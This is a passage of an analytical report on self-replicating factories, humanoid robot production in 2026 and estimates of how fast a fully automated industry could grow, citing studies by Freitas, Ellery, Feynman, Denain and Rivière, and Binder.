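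The same soil can supply every element, so the hardest element to obtain determines how much soil is needed. The lunar design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory, or 4,500 tonnes for a complete copy. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 300,000 tonnes. But in every case Freitas and Zachary considered, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90 per cent of the materials. They therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest from Earth.

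The team called these imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. The proceedings mention closure of 90 to 96 per cent, but that figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to replicate. The soil calculation shows only that the right elements are present. Lunar soil is about 20 per cent silicon, for example, but a factory there could not necessarily make computer chips.

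The team proposed reaching closure in stages. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to build another. The robot would then learn to make other products, then to work from metal bars and sheets instead of finished parts, and finally to work from soil and ore. The Columbia team's robot, which an operator steered, has not completed the first stage.

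### Why closure by mass misleads

A factory with 96 per cent closure by mass imports 4 per cent of what it needs, so one tonne of imports supports 25 tonnes of factory. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer, Friedman, who made this calculation for lunar manufacturing. The calculation is useful for that purpose because every tonne sent to the Moon is expensive, but it doesn't show how fast the factory could grow if imports were scarce.

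Suppose a 1,000-tonne factory could double its mass every year with unlimited supplies, and that it imports only chips, which make up 4 per cent of its mass. In the first year it receives 40 tonnes of chips, exactly enough to double to 2,000 tonnes. If the supply grows by 10 per cent a year, the factory gets 44 tonnes in the second year but needs 80 to double. It can therefore add only 1,100 tonnes, which is 55 per cent growth. Growth falls to 39 per cent in the third year and 16 per cent in the tenth. After ten years the factory weighs about 17,000 tonnes, whereas doubling every year would have brought it to more than a million.

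Over time, the factory's growth rate approaches that of the chip supply. If the chip supply grows by 10 per cent a year, the factory cannot keep doubling faster than about every 7.3 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1).

Raising closure to 99 per cent would let each tonne of chips support 100 tonnes of factory instead of 25. The factory could become four times as large, but that is only two extra doublings, after which growth would again approach 10 per cent a year. The scarcest import determines how fast the factory can keep growing, while closure by mass affects how large it can get with a given supply. To sustain faster growth, the system would have to use fewer chips per tonne every year, replace them with something else or make them itself.

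The assumption of a fixed 10 per cent is strict, because chip makers might expand faster for a large customer and the factory could outbid other buyers for a while. How far chip supply could keep up in a fast-growing economy is a separate question, but a factory that imports chips can't overcome a chip shortage by making more steel.

Closure by mass also doesn't show how much equipment is needed to make the missing parts. Friedman noted that making a few ounces of chips takes many tonnes of machinery, and Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1. Going from 96 to 100 per cent closure could therefore mean adding more equipment than the original factory contained. A more informative description of a design would list each import, the amount needed per copy and how quickly its supply could grow.

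### Simplifying the design

One way to raise closure is to reduce how many different things the system has to make. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) proposes a lunar factory of about 10 tonnes, a tenth of the mass of the NASA seed. Ellery aims to use as few materials, chemical processes, types of part and manufacturing methods, and as little assembly, as possible. The factory would extract its metals mainly by one process, in which an electric current removes the oxygen from metal oxides in molten calcium chloride at 950 °C. It would use 3D printers to make its two main components, electric motors and vacuum tubes. The motors could drive everything from diggers to the printers themselves, and the tubes would do the switching in the factory's computers.

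Ellery chose vacuum tubes over chips because making solid-state electronics would be "virtually impossible on the moon", as he put it in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*. But a basic logic operation such as AND takes two tubes, and a current AI processor contains tens of billions of transistors. A factory with tube computers might therefore achieve parts closure by making all of its own parts, but give up information closure because it would still need an AI on Earth to run it.

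The factory would also import salt, because the Moon has little sodium or chlorine. An existing factory could keep running by recycling its salt, but each new copy would need its own supply. Ellery presents this as a deliberate safety feature, since people on Earth could withhold salt to stop the factories from multiplying.

Ellery estimates that replication would take three to six months, based on a short calculation. Extracting aluminium from ore takes about 350 megajoules per kilogram, so a one-megawatt supply could produce 10 tonnes in 40 days. Ellery calls his estimate conservative compared with that figure. But the 40 days account only for the energy needed to extract the metal, and printing and assembling the parts could take much longer.

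Experimental work has focused on the motor. By 2020, Ellery's group had printed the core of the rotor, the part that spins, from plastic filled with iron particles, and had built and tested a small motor with printed magnets from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The wiring caused the most trouble. Coils printed from copper-filled plastic carried small currents but melted at the power a motor needs. Coils etched from copper sheet worked in a flat motor but were proving hard to wind into an ordinary one. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) reports working motors that still performed poorly, again because of the coils.

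These experiments show that a printer can make the parts of a working motor, but not that it could make them from lunar soil, because the 2020 motors used materials such as neodymium magnets and a plastic made from corn. Ellery expects to replace the plastic with silicone on the Moon, but the factory as a whole still exists only as a design.

### Accepting imports

The RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic filament, leaves the difficult parts to suppliers. Ellery reports that it can print many of its own plastic parts, but not its steel rods, screws, bearings, motors, wiring or control boards. Its achievement is modest, but it does make useful parts for the next printer from materials that anyone can buy.

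The list of parts that self-replicating 3D printers can't make for themselves has shrunk slowly. Fabbaloo's *Researchers Explore 3D Printed Control For Distributed Manufacturing* (2025) reported that people who build these printers still buy the motors, sensors and control electronics. The article covered a preprint, *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, which claims the first open-source printer able to make its own motors, solenoids, memory and control elements. The printed solenoids, electromagnets that push or pull a rod, delivered 108 microjoules, compared with 99 for conventional ones. The printed motor performed about as well as commercial units.

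The memory is much further behind. Its working mechanical version stores 1,639 bits per gram, so a memory holding the 272 billion bits that describe NASA's lunar seed would weigh about 166 tonnes, more than the seed itself. A desktop printer needs a far shorter description, so the memory may be good enough for that. The preprint presents the work as an advance towards self-replication. A printer that makes these components would still need to assemble them into another printer.

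*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) proposes a more ambitious machine that would also depend on imports. The "Autofac" would be a metal box one metre across, weighing about 50 kilograms, with robot arms and miniature machine tools inside. Someone would feed it a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and it would build a second Autofac in about five weeks. By weight, the supplies would be 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including all the electronics.

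Feynman's five-week estimate starts from the year he thinks a machinist would need to build the contents of a machine shop. Machine tools at one-fifth scale would work five times as fast, and running day and night would make the Autofac another four times faster. He then doubles the time because robot arms are clumsier than people, which gives 52 ÷ 5 ÷ 4 × 2, or about five weeks. A professional machinist confirmed the one-year figure, but the adjustments are Feynman's own guesses.

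The Autofac shows why we need to distinguish between kinds of closure. It would make nearly all of its steel parts, but at first it would produce none of its own steel or electricity, and its AI would run mostly in a distant data centre. Feynman wants later Autofacs to build windmills and a steel mill on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Each new machine would then need only an imported "starter pack" of about one kilogram. He envisages a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three. The last doubling would add half a billion machines in about five weeks, so suppliers would have to deliver roughly 100 million sets of electronics a week. The supply of imports would probably limit growth long before then.

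William Bradley, a consultant at NASA, explored a similar idea in 1980. According to Freitas and Merkle, he visited a machinery company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, which had its own machine shop, foundry and toolmaking shop. He concluded that a machine shop with skilled operators and enough raw materials could copy itself. Robots could perhaps replace the operators, but their computer chips would have to come from outside. Feynman thinks AI can now supply the machinist's skill, but the shop would still have to import the chips.

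One reader of Feynman's post thought he had underestimated how much work the starter pack would take compared with the steel, and believed that a remotely operated Autofac with imported electronics had been technically possible for decades but could not compete on cost. Another pointed out that manufacturers choose plastic casings and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper, so a machine restricted to steel would be less efficient than the industry around it. A third described a company that still needed people after more than a decade of trying to automate its machining completely, although its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more.

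Feynman replied that hardened steel can cut ordinary steel, as it did before carbide came into use, and that a simpler machine would replicate faster. His reply answers the technical objection better than the economic one. As he acknowledges, an Autofac would have to produce things worth more than the supplies it consumed. His post offers a design and some rough estimates, but no prototype to test whether it would do so.

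### Enlarging the system

A system can also increase its closure by taking in its suppliers, then their suppliers, and so on. Henry Ford did much of this at the River Rouge complex outside Detroit, where construction began in 1918. Ships brought iron ore, timber and limestone from Ford's own mines, forests and quarries, and the complex made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making and assembling car parts. To copy itself, however, the complex would also have needed to make its furnaces, rolling mills, machine tools and railway.

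The world's industrial base as a whole does make all of these things. It includes chip plants and the companies that equip them, so at that scale chips don't count as imports.

Unlike the lunar factory and the Autofac, this system already exists, so nobody has to work out the smallest set of machines that can make itself or find a simpler replacement for chips. But its seed is the entire industrial economy, which is too large to land on the Moon or fit into a metal box. Whether it makes its parts fast enough depends on the speed wanted. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes more than 23 years to double, far longer than any of the replication times in the designs.

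The system also still depends on workers, much as it depends on the chips in the earlier example. If there are too few workers, the factories cannot make up for the shortage by building more machines unless those machines can do the workers' jobs.

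## What robots contribute to building robots in 2026

Robots already do some of the workers' jobs in factories that make robots. Companies and journalists have used "robots building robots", or a similar phrase, to describe three plants that started up in 2026: UBTECH's in Liuzhou, XPENG's in Guangzhou and 1X's in Hayward. Where humanoids work in these plants, they mostly carry and sort parts, while people and special-purpose machines assemble the robots.

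### Three factories

UBTECH has described its plant in the most detail. According to Global Times' *Robots building robots*, two of the company's models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, take boxes off pallets, stack them, and load and carry parts. Both move on wheels, although UBTECH classes them as humanoids. For final assembly, the plant uses driverless carts, worktables that rotate 360 degrees, lifting devices for heavy parts, and robot arms designed to work beside people. The arms help workers tighten screws and finish components, according to a Vietnamese report, Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*.

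Each humanoid needs more than 2,000 screws of about 50 kinds, and dedicated stations control how deep and how tight each one goes, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*. Driving screws at a fixed station is ordinary factory automation, which car and phone manufacturers also use. It requires none of the general skill that would make a humanoid worth buying.

The Liuzhou plant handles sub-assembly, final assembly, testing and storage, and relies on suppliers for much of what it assembles. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTECH, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without China's supply chain, unless a company gave up on controlling costs. The opening announcement, as reported by Global Times, did not include the number of workers or a breakdown of which assembly steps people do and which machines do.

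XPENG, a Chinese electric car maker, announced in *IRON, the World's First Advanced General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* (2026) that it had commissioned production lines for its IRON humanoid and had automated more than 80 per cent of their "core processes". It did not list those processes or describe humanoids doing any of them. A line of fixed arms and conveyors could meet that description without any humanoids, though the headline of Business Today's *Forget car factories* calls the plant "a factory where robots make robots". The first IRON walked off the line by itself, but this only demonstrated that it could walk. XPENG developed the three AI chips in each robot but did not say in the announcement where the motors and gears come from.

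Reports seem to conflict on whether 1X uses its Neo robots to build other Neos. TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* describes the company's factory video, in which Neos carry, sort and gather parts while many people assemble robots that hang from stands, attaching the limbs and fitting the face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the plant does not use Neos to build Neos. Both reports could be right if fetching gears from a bin doesn't count as building, or if the Neos did it only for the camera. According to TechRadar, the video's final scene, in which an engineer inspects a robot, was clearly staged. A video also can't show how many hours a day the Neos do this work, or whether someone out of shot was controlling them.

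### Capacity and output

A plant's capacity is the number of robots it could make if it ran as designed, with enough parts, workers and orders, not the number it has made. UBTECH says the Liuzhou plant can finish a robot every ten minutes and make more than 10,000 a year. These figures are consistent if the plant runs one eight-hour shift a day, since 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or some 210 shifts. Running day and night, it could in theory make more than 50,000 a year.

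UBTECH's sales have been far below its capacity. By the end of 2025, it could make more than 6,000 Walker S humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card*, but it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year, as the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) reports. It sold another 921 in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that rate, a year's sales would use less than a fifth of the capacity at Liuzhou.

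In November 2025, UBTECH (2025) had planned to reach a capacity of 5,000 industrial humanoids a year in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027, which means the larger plant opened ahead of schedule. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) also mentions an annual production target of 10,000. To sell that many full-size robots in 2026, UBTECH would have to sell about ten times as many in the second half as in the first.

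Other manufacturers have similar gaps between plan and output. XPENG wants to make more than 1,000 robots a month and up to a million a year by 2030, but in September it had not delivered one to a paying customer, according to Finance.ua's *XPeng запустила виробництво гуманоїдів IRON*. In April, Denain and Rivière estimated that the American company Agility Robotics was making 150 to 500 humanoids a year in a plant with a target of 10,000. 1X says its Hayward plant also has a capacity of 10,000 and expects to deliver its first robots this year, but TechRadar could not find out how many people have ordered a Neo.

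Some companies make humanoids in large numbers. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a Chinese company, had built 20,000 robots in total by September. According to HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026), it had built about 5,000 by the end of 2025, so it made roughly 15,000 in about nine months.

Totals for the whole industry depend on what counts as a humanoid. HK01 ranks UBTECH first in the world for the first half of 2026, with 16,123 sales, but 15,202 of those robots were not full-size. The research firm Counterpoint puts worldwide shipments in the same period at just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). AgiBot and Unitree account for nearly 17,000 of these, leaving only about 5,000 for all other companies, so Counterpoint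 must have excluded most of UBTECH's smaller models.

### How fast production could grow with people in charge

Denain and Rivière's study gives the most careful estimate of how fast robot production could expand while people still run the factories. Current production levels differ greatly between types of robot.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
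| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids, because customers already use four-legged robots for inspection and security. But humanoid production has stayed close to its trend since their study appeared. Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 is nearly four times that of a year earlier, a doubling time of about six months. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids for the full year, about three times Epoch AI's figure for 2025, which would be slightly slower growth. Most demand for humanoids still comes from outside factories. Over the next five years, Counterpoint expects service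 and industrial work to replace entertainment and the collection of training data as the main source of growth.

Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to estimate how much a sudden surge in demand would speed up production growth. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year for American tanks, and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold for Soviet tanks. In the cases they consider most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

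Production of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 or 2.2 gives 3.2-fold or 5.1-fold annual growth, so production would double every five to seven months. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth first slows somewhat and that production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Three years of wartime acceleration would then raise it to 10 to 30 million a year.

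The comparison is loose, and some cases fall outside the range. American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, grew 4.65-fold a year, while the war in Ukraine raised the growth of small attack drones only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold. Robots that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and no customer for robots has that power.

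Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at what a manufacturer would physically need, starting with a factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories instead of robots.

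The component most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but turns weakly, and the reducer trades speed for turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In Epoch AI's reference design, six are planetary reducers, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four are cycloidal reducers, of which it makes about 2 million:

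3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Either type of reducer limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. This figure counts every reducer in the world, including those that other machines need, so the true limit is lower. Hands with many small motors could also raise the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. The next scarcest parts are torque sensors, with enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and roller screws, with enough for 1.5 million. Cameras and batteries are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market.

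Suppliers can expand, however. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for chips, and can be made outside a clean room. Existing plans suggest that output will at least quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière base their most cautious forecast, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, mainly on this expansion. If demand surges, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. These forecasts are lower than the wartime comparison gives, but they deserve more weight because they are based on a specific part and a construction schedule.

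Building factories that could make 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. That is a small workforce for such an output, but it leaves out the people who make the reducers, motors, chips and steel. The industry could still depend on many of these people even if almost no one worked in its assembly halls.

### Is control all that is missing?

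All these forecasts assume that robots suddenly become capable of most manual work. Binder thinks AGI would make them capable, because the machinery already exists and lacks only a competent controller. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. Machines controlled remotely by people have handled radioactive material, built structures under water and performed surgery.

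A reader of Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI that couldn't learn to do so would not be very intelligent. On this view, an AGI could operate existing robots without waiting for years of robotics research.

Robot companies' practice gives this argument some support, because remote control is useful only if a robot's body can do more than its software can already manage. UBTECH used remote control as well as AI models for industrial tasks in the first half of 2026, according to a Russian report, *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026). The Deccan Herald reported that 1X planned to have employees remotely control household Neos when the robots could not manage alone, and to use these sessions to teach the robots new tasks.

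The usual explanation for the gap is a lack of training data. Language models learned from an enormous stock of text, and nothing comparable exists for physical movement. Inference Magazine adds that a robot's practice is slow and its failures are expensive. Google once ran a room full of robot arms that attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed it. Simulation is cheaper, but simulators model large movements better than they model how a cable bends or a screw catches. These are good reasons to doubt that present methods will soon produce a capable robot, but they are weaker objections to Binder's claim, which applies only if an AI can already learn new jobs as readily as people do.

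Objections to the hardware are harder for him to answer, because an AGI would have to work with the same robot hands. Inference Magazine quotes a comparison of human and robot hands from the newsletter Construction Physics. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, has 94. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, whereas NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, one of the most advanced, 4 kilograms. Electric motors also lose strength quickly as they shrink, and small ones get hot. XPENG advertises that each of IRON's hands can move in 21 independent ways, but that figure doesn't measure touch or strength.

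Rodney Brooks, the best-known critic of humanoids, directed MIT's AI laboratory and helped create the Roomba. He told the Deccan Herald that people have no established way to record, store and communicate what fingers feel, as they have for words and pictures. He therefore doubts that robots trained mainly on video will ever match human hands, and he expects most of the money invested in today's humanoids to be lost. Other researchers answer that they can add touch sensors or record the forces on a robot's joints while a person controls it, though nobody knows whether this would be cheap enough.

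Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks is judging present robots and training methods, and he thinks people will not create artificial intelligence in the full sense for another 300 years. Someone could accept everything he says about video data and still believe that an AGI would make robots far more useful if one arrived.

Binder replies that much work doesn't require touch. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, also says a general-purpose robot doesn't need human dexterity to be valuable. Binder adds that factories could change the work to suit the robot, for example by mounting a tool directly on its arm instead of giving it a hand to hold the tool.

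The hook is a good example, but it doesn't fully support Binder's argument. A farmer with one hook may still have a natural hand for the delicate work, and can take as long as the job requires. Speed also mattered little in the remote-controlled work Binder lists, which people did remotely because being there in person was unsafe or difficult. On a line that finishes a robot every ten minutes, an operator who took five times as long as a worker on the spot would be too slow to be useful.

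A company could settle much of this dispute without waiting for AGI by having skilled operators try every job in a factory using its robots by remote control. Jobs where the operators kept up with ordinary workers would need only better control of the robots, while the rest would need a better robot hand or a redesign before better AI could help.

Developing better robot hands would take time even with AGI. ARIA, a British research funding agency, supports projects on electronic skin, artificial muscles and magnetic replacements for gearboxes. An AI could propose materials and layouts for these, but Inference Magazine points out that simulation can't fully replace testing whether a sensor survives a month of hard use.

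Binder is probably right about carrying, loading and simple assembly, where the machinery exists and mostly lacks a competent controller. The case remains unproven for work that depends on touch or on a strong, compact hand. Manufacturers can redesign products to avoid such work, but each product needs its own redesign, which must also be tested.

Safety is another problem. Brooks says he would not stand within three feet of a walking humanoid, because the powerful motors it needs to be useful make it dangerous when it falls. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, which sets technical standards, doesn't consider humanoids inherently unsafe but wants clear guidelines for them. The danger is greatest in plants like today's, where robots and people share the floor. In a factory without people, a falling robot would damage only equipment. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics built industrial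 robots that were safe to stand beside, but industry observers say they sold poorly because the safety mechanisms made them less precise.

### Success rates and unattended work

An Agility executive and a sceptic like Brooks could agree on what a robot did in a demonstration and still disagree about whether it could keep doing it all week. Brooks once advised a student who was starting a robotics company to picture the whole task as a sheet of graph paper, with the student's research filling one square and deployment, reliability and manufacturing filling the others.

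Manufacturers have published little about how well their robots perform and what they cost to run, and UBTECH's figures for 2026 are an example. According to Kiến Thức, UBTECH's AI model for unloading goods succeeded 75 per cent of the time in the laboratory. The company has not fully published how long its robots work continuously, how often people have to intervene, what maintenance costs, or how long a robot takes to pay for itself.

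How often a robot with a 75 per cent success rate needs human help depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose it unloads one box a minute. If every failure needs a person, someone has to step in 15 times an hour. If a failed attempt leaves the box where it was and the robot can try up to three times, only 1 box in 64 (0.25³) needs a person, or about one an hour. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but the robot would probably fail every time on a crushed or awkwardly wedged box.

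Assembly allows fewer errors, since a product contains many parts and one bad joint can ruin it. A robot that tightened 99.9 per cent of screws correctly would average two mistakes per 2,000-screw humanoid, and only about one humanoid in seven would have no mistakes. At 99.99 per cent, about four in five would have none. This is a good reason for using dedicated tightening stations that measure each screw, even if a humanoid could use a screwdriver.

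Companies' other claims provide little evidence about unattended work. Each robot made in Liuzhou passes more than four hours of testing to check that it keeps running, but these tests don't show whether it can do a job without help. UBTECH says that its Cruzr Y1 can find, grasp and place objects independently, and XPENG says that IRON can do complex tasks without remote operation, but neither claim includes a failure rate. AGIBOT (2026) reports that its G2 robots do real production tasks on an electronics line at the manufacturer Longcheer. This is better evidence of usefulness than a laboratory test, but the report doesn't include hours worked or error rates.

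The number of hours between human interventions determines how many people a robot workforce still needs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot which replaced one worker at $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At half the pace and half the running time, it would take 24 weeks, which is still an excellent investment. But if every robot needed its own minder, the robots would save no labour. If each robot needed one three-minute intervention an hour, one person could look after at most 20 robots, and a million robots would need at least 50,000 people on duty at all times.

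### Work that people still do

Robots would have to take over the remaining assembly work before people could leave the supply chain. Cables, connectors and soft materials are likely to be harder to handle than boxes, because they change shape when a machine grips them. Neo, for example, has a knitted cover that closes with a zip. Robots would also have to notice faults that nobody had listed in advance, such as an unfamiliar noise in a gearbox, and trace them to the step that caused them.

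In the suppliers' factories that make reducers, machine tools cut and grind gears automatically, but people set up the tools, replace worn cutters and decide what to do with a faulty batch. People do similar jobs in the plants that make motors, magnets, sensors and chips. Automating these plants may depend less on humanoids than on building these skills into the equipment.

Building a new factory is less repetitive than assembly-line work. Denain and Rivière point out that after the building is up, people must still install precision equipment, check that it works to specification and develop the production process. An assembly-line worker repeats a task thousands of times, so a robot has many chances to learn it. Someone installing a grinding machine works in a different building each time, and an error of a fraction of a millimetre may show up only weeks later, in the gears the machine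 produces. The mines, power lines and railways that supply the factory also need irregular work, often outdoors.

Repair may be the last job that people can hand over to robots. Breakdowns vary and often happen in hard-to-reach places, and the repairer has to diagnose the fault before replacing anything. A robot workforce would have to repair the factories' machines and its own robots, including the ones that do the repairs. Until it could, every additional machine would add to the work of human mechanics, however few people remained on the assembly line.

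## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

If robots could do all of this work, including the repairs, factories could turn most of their output into more factories and robots without running short of workers. Each new factory would speed up the building of the next. This accelerating physical growth is called an industrial explosion. The main estimates put its early speed at roughly one doubling a year, whereas physical output today takes decades to double. These estimates all assume that robots can do the work.

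### Two quick estimates

In a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple that, and people who lose office jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down. Even tenfold looks generous, since twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials. The gain could also happen only once. In the second stage, robots replace the labourers, so the workforce itself can multiply. In the third, molecular-scale machines take over production, if they can be built.

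Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. One compares the equipment in factories with what the factories produce:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value of yearly output

American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they had. The note inverts the ratio and gives both figures in billions instead of trillions, but neither error changes the answer, because the worked example uses the correct ratio and the units cancel out. Davidson and Hadshar then reduce the two-year estimate to one year or less, mainly because automated factories could run day and night and AI managers might make them two to four times as productive.

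Their other estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself, its cost divided by the value of its yearly work (the note inverts this ratio too). An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as effectively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But manufacturers can now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, manufacturers would have to recover that cost in about one year, and builders would have to put up factories much faster than they do now. After allowing for these problems, and for savings on human engineers, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year or less, though they put less weight on this method.

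Both calculations leave out part of the system. The $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, and a self-replicating industry would have to reproduce those as well.

### The von Neumann growth rate

Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate the growth of an economy that makes everything it uses. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

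An imaginary economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. The product serves both as a raw material and as equipment. Let x be the yearly output, and let

- a be the share of output that production uses up,
- b be the amount of equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and
- d be the share of the equipment that wears out each year.

The economy then needs bx of equipment. Each year it uses up ax as materials and dbx to replace worn equipment. To grow at a rate g, it must also add gbx of new equipment. If nobody consumes anything, these three uses account for all the output:

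x = ax + dbx + gbx

Dividing by x and rearranging gives

g = (1 − a)/b − d.

With a = 0.5, b = 0.667 and d = 0.07, g is 0.68 a year. For example, 200 tonnes of equipment would produce 300 tonnes a year. Of these, 150 would be used for materials and 14 for replacements, leaving 136 to add to the original 200. New equipment starts producing at once, so growth compounds during the year, and the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.02 years.

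The result depends mostly on b. If the same output needed twice as much equipment, g would fall to about 0.3. Wear matters much less, since g would rise only to 0.75 if equipment never wore out.

Today's economies grow more slowly because people consume most of what they produce. Binder puts the American share at about four-fifths, and explains that building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. If people in the imaginary economy consumed four-fifths of the 150 tonnes left after materials, only 16 tonnes would remain for expansion, and growth would fall to 8 per cent.

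### From one product to 398 sectors

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the same calculation for the American economy, using the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could prepare for war.

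With 398 sectors, a, b and d become tables of numbers. One column of the first table is a kind of recipe, listing the dollars' worth of steel, glass, electricity and so on that go into a dollar's worth of cars. Call this table A. A second table, B, lists the equipment and buildings that each sector needs, and a third, D, lists what it must replace each year. If x is now the list of all 398 outputs, the balance has the same form as before:

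x = Ax + Dx + gBx

A theorem about tables of this kind shows that one mix of outputs can sustain the highest growth rate, with every sector growing at the same rate. An economy that made too much steel and too few machine tools would have to leave some steel unused until machine-tool production caught up. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Robots make up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent.

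Binder also ran a coarser version of the calculation for 18 developed countries. Assuming free labour and present working hours, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, where he considers the data unreliable. The American result is therefore not peculiar to the United States, although a flaw in the method would affect every country.

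### What each cost takes away

For his main figures, Binder assumes that plants run around the clock, as they might in a wartime emergency, with pauses for maintenance, cooling and tool changes. He starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. The table also gives his results for present working hours and for the theoretical maximum, in which no machine stops. The last column is calculated directly from the emergency rate.

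| Cost added | Growth rate, present hours | Growth rate, emergency hours | Growth rate, no stops | Doubling time, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

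The cost of robots reduces the growth rate only slightly because Binder assumes that one $30,000 robot, working almost nonstop, does the work of about four full-time employees.

The cost of computing is far less certain. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably match a human brain. If so, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. When Binder makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, growth at emergency hours drops to 0.46, but he does not test the top of Carlsmith's range. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, the servers would cost about $330,000 per worker, against $7,500 for the robot body. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a great deal, but expects falling computing costs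 to solve the problem fairly soon.

### Ores and fuels

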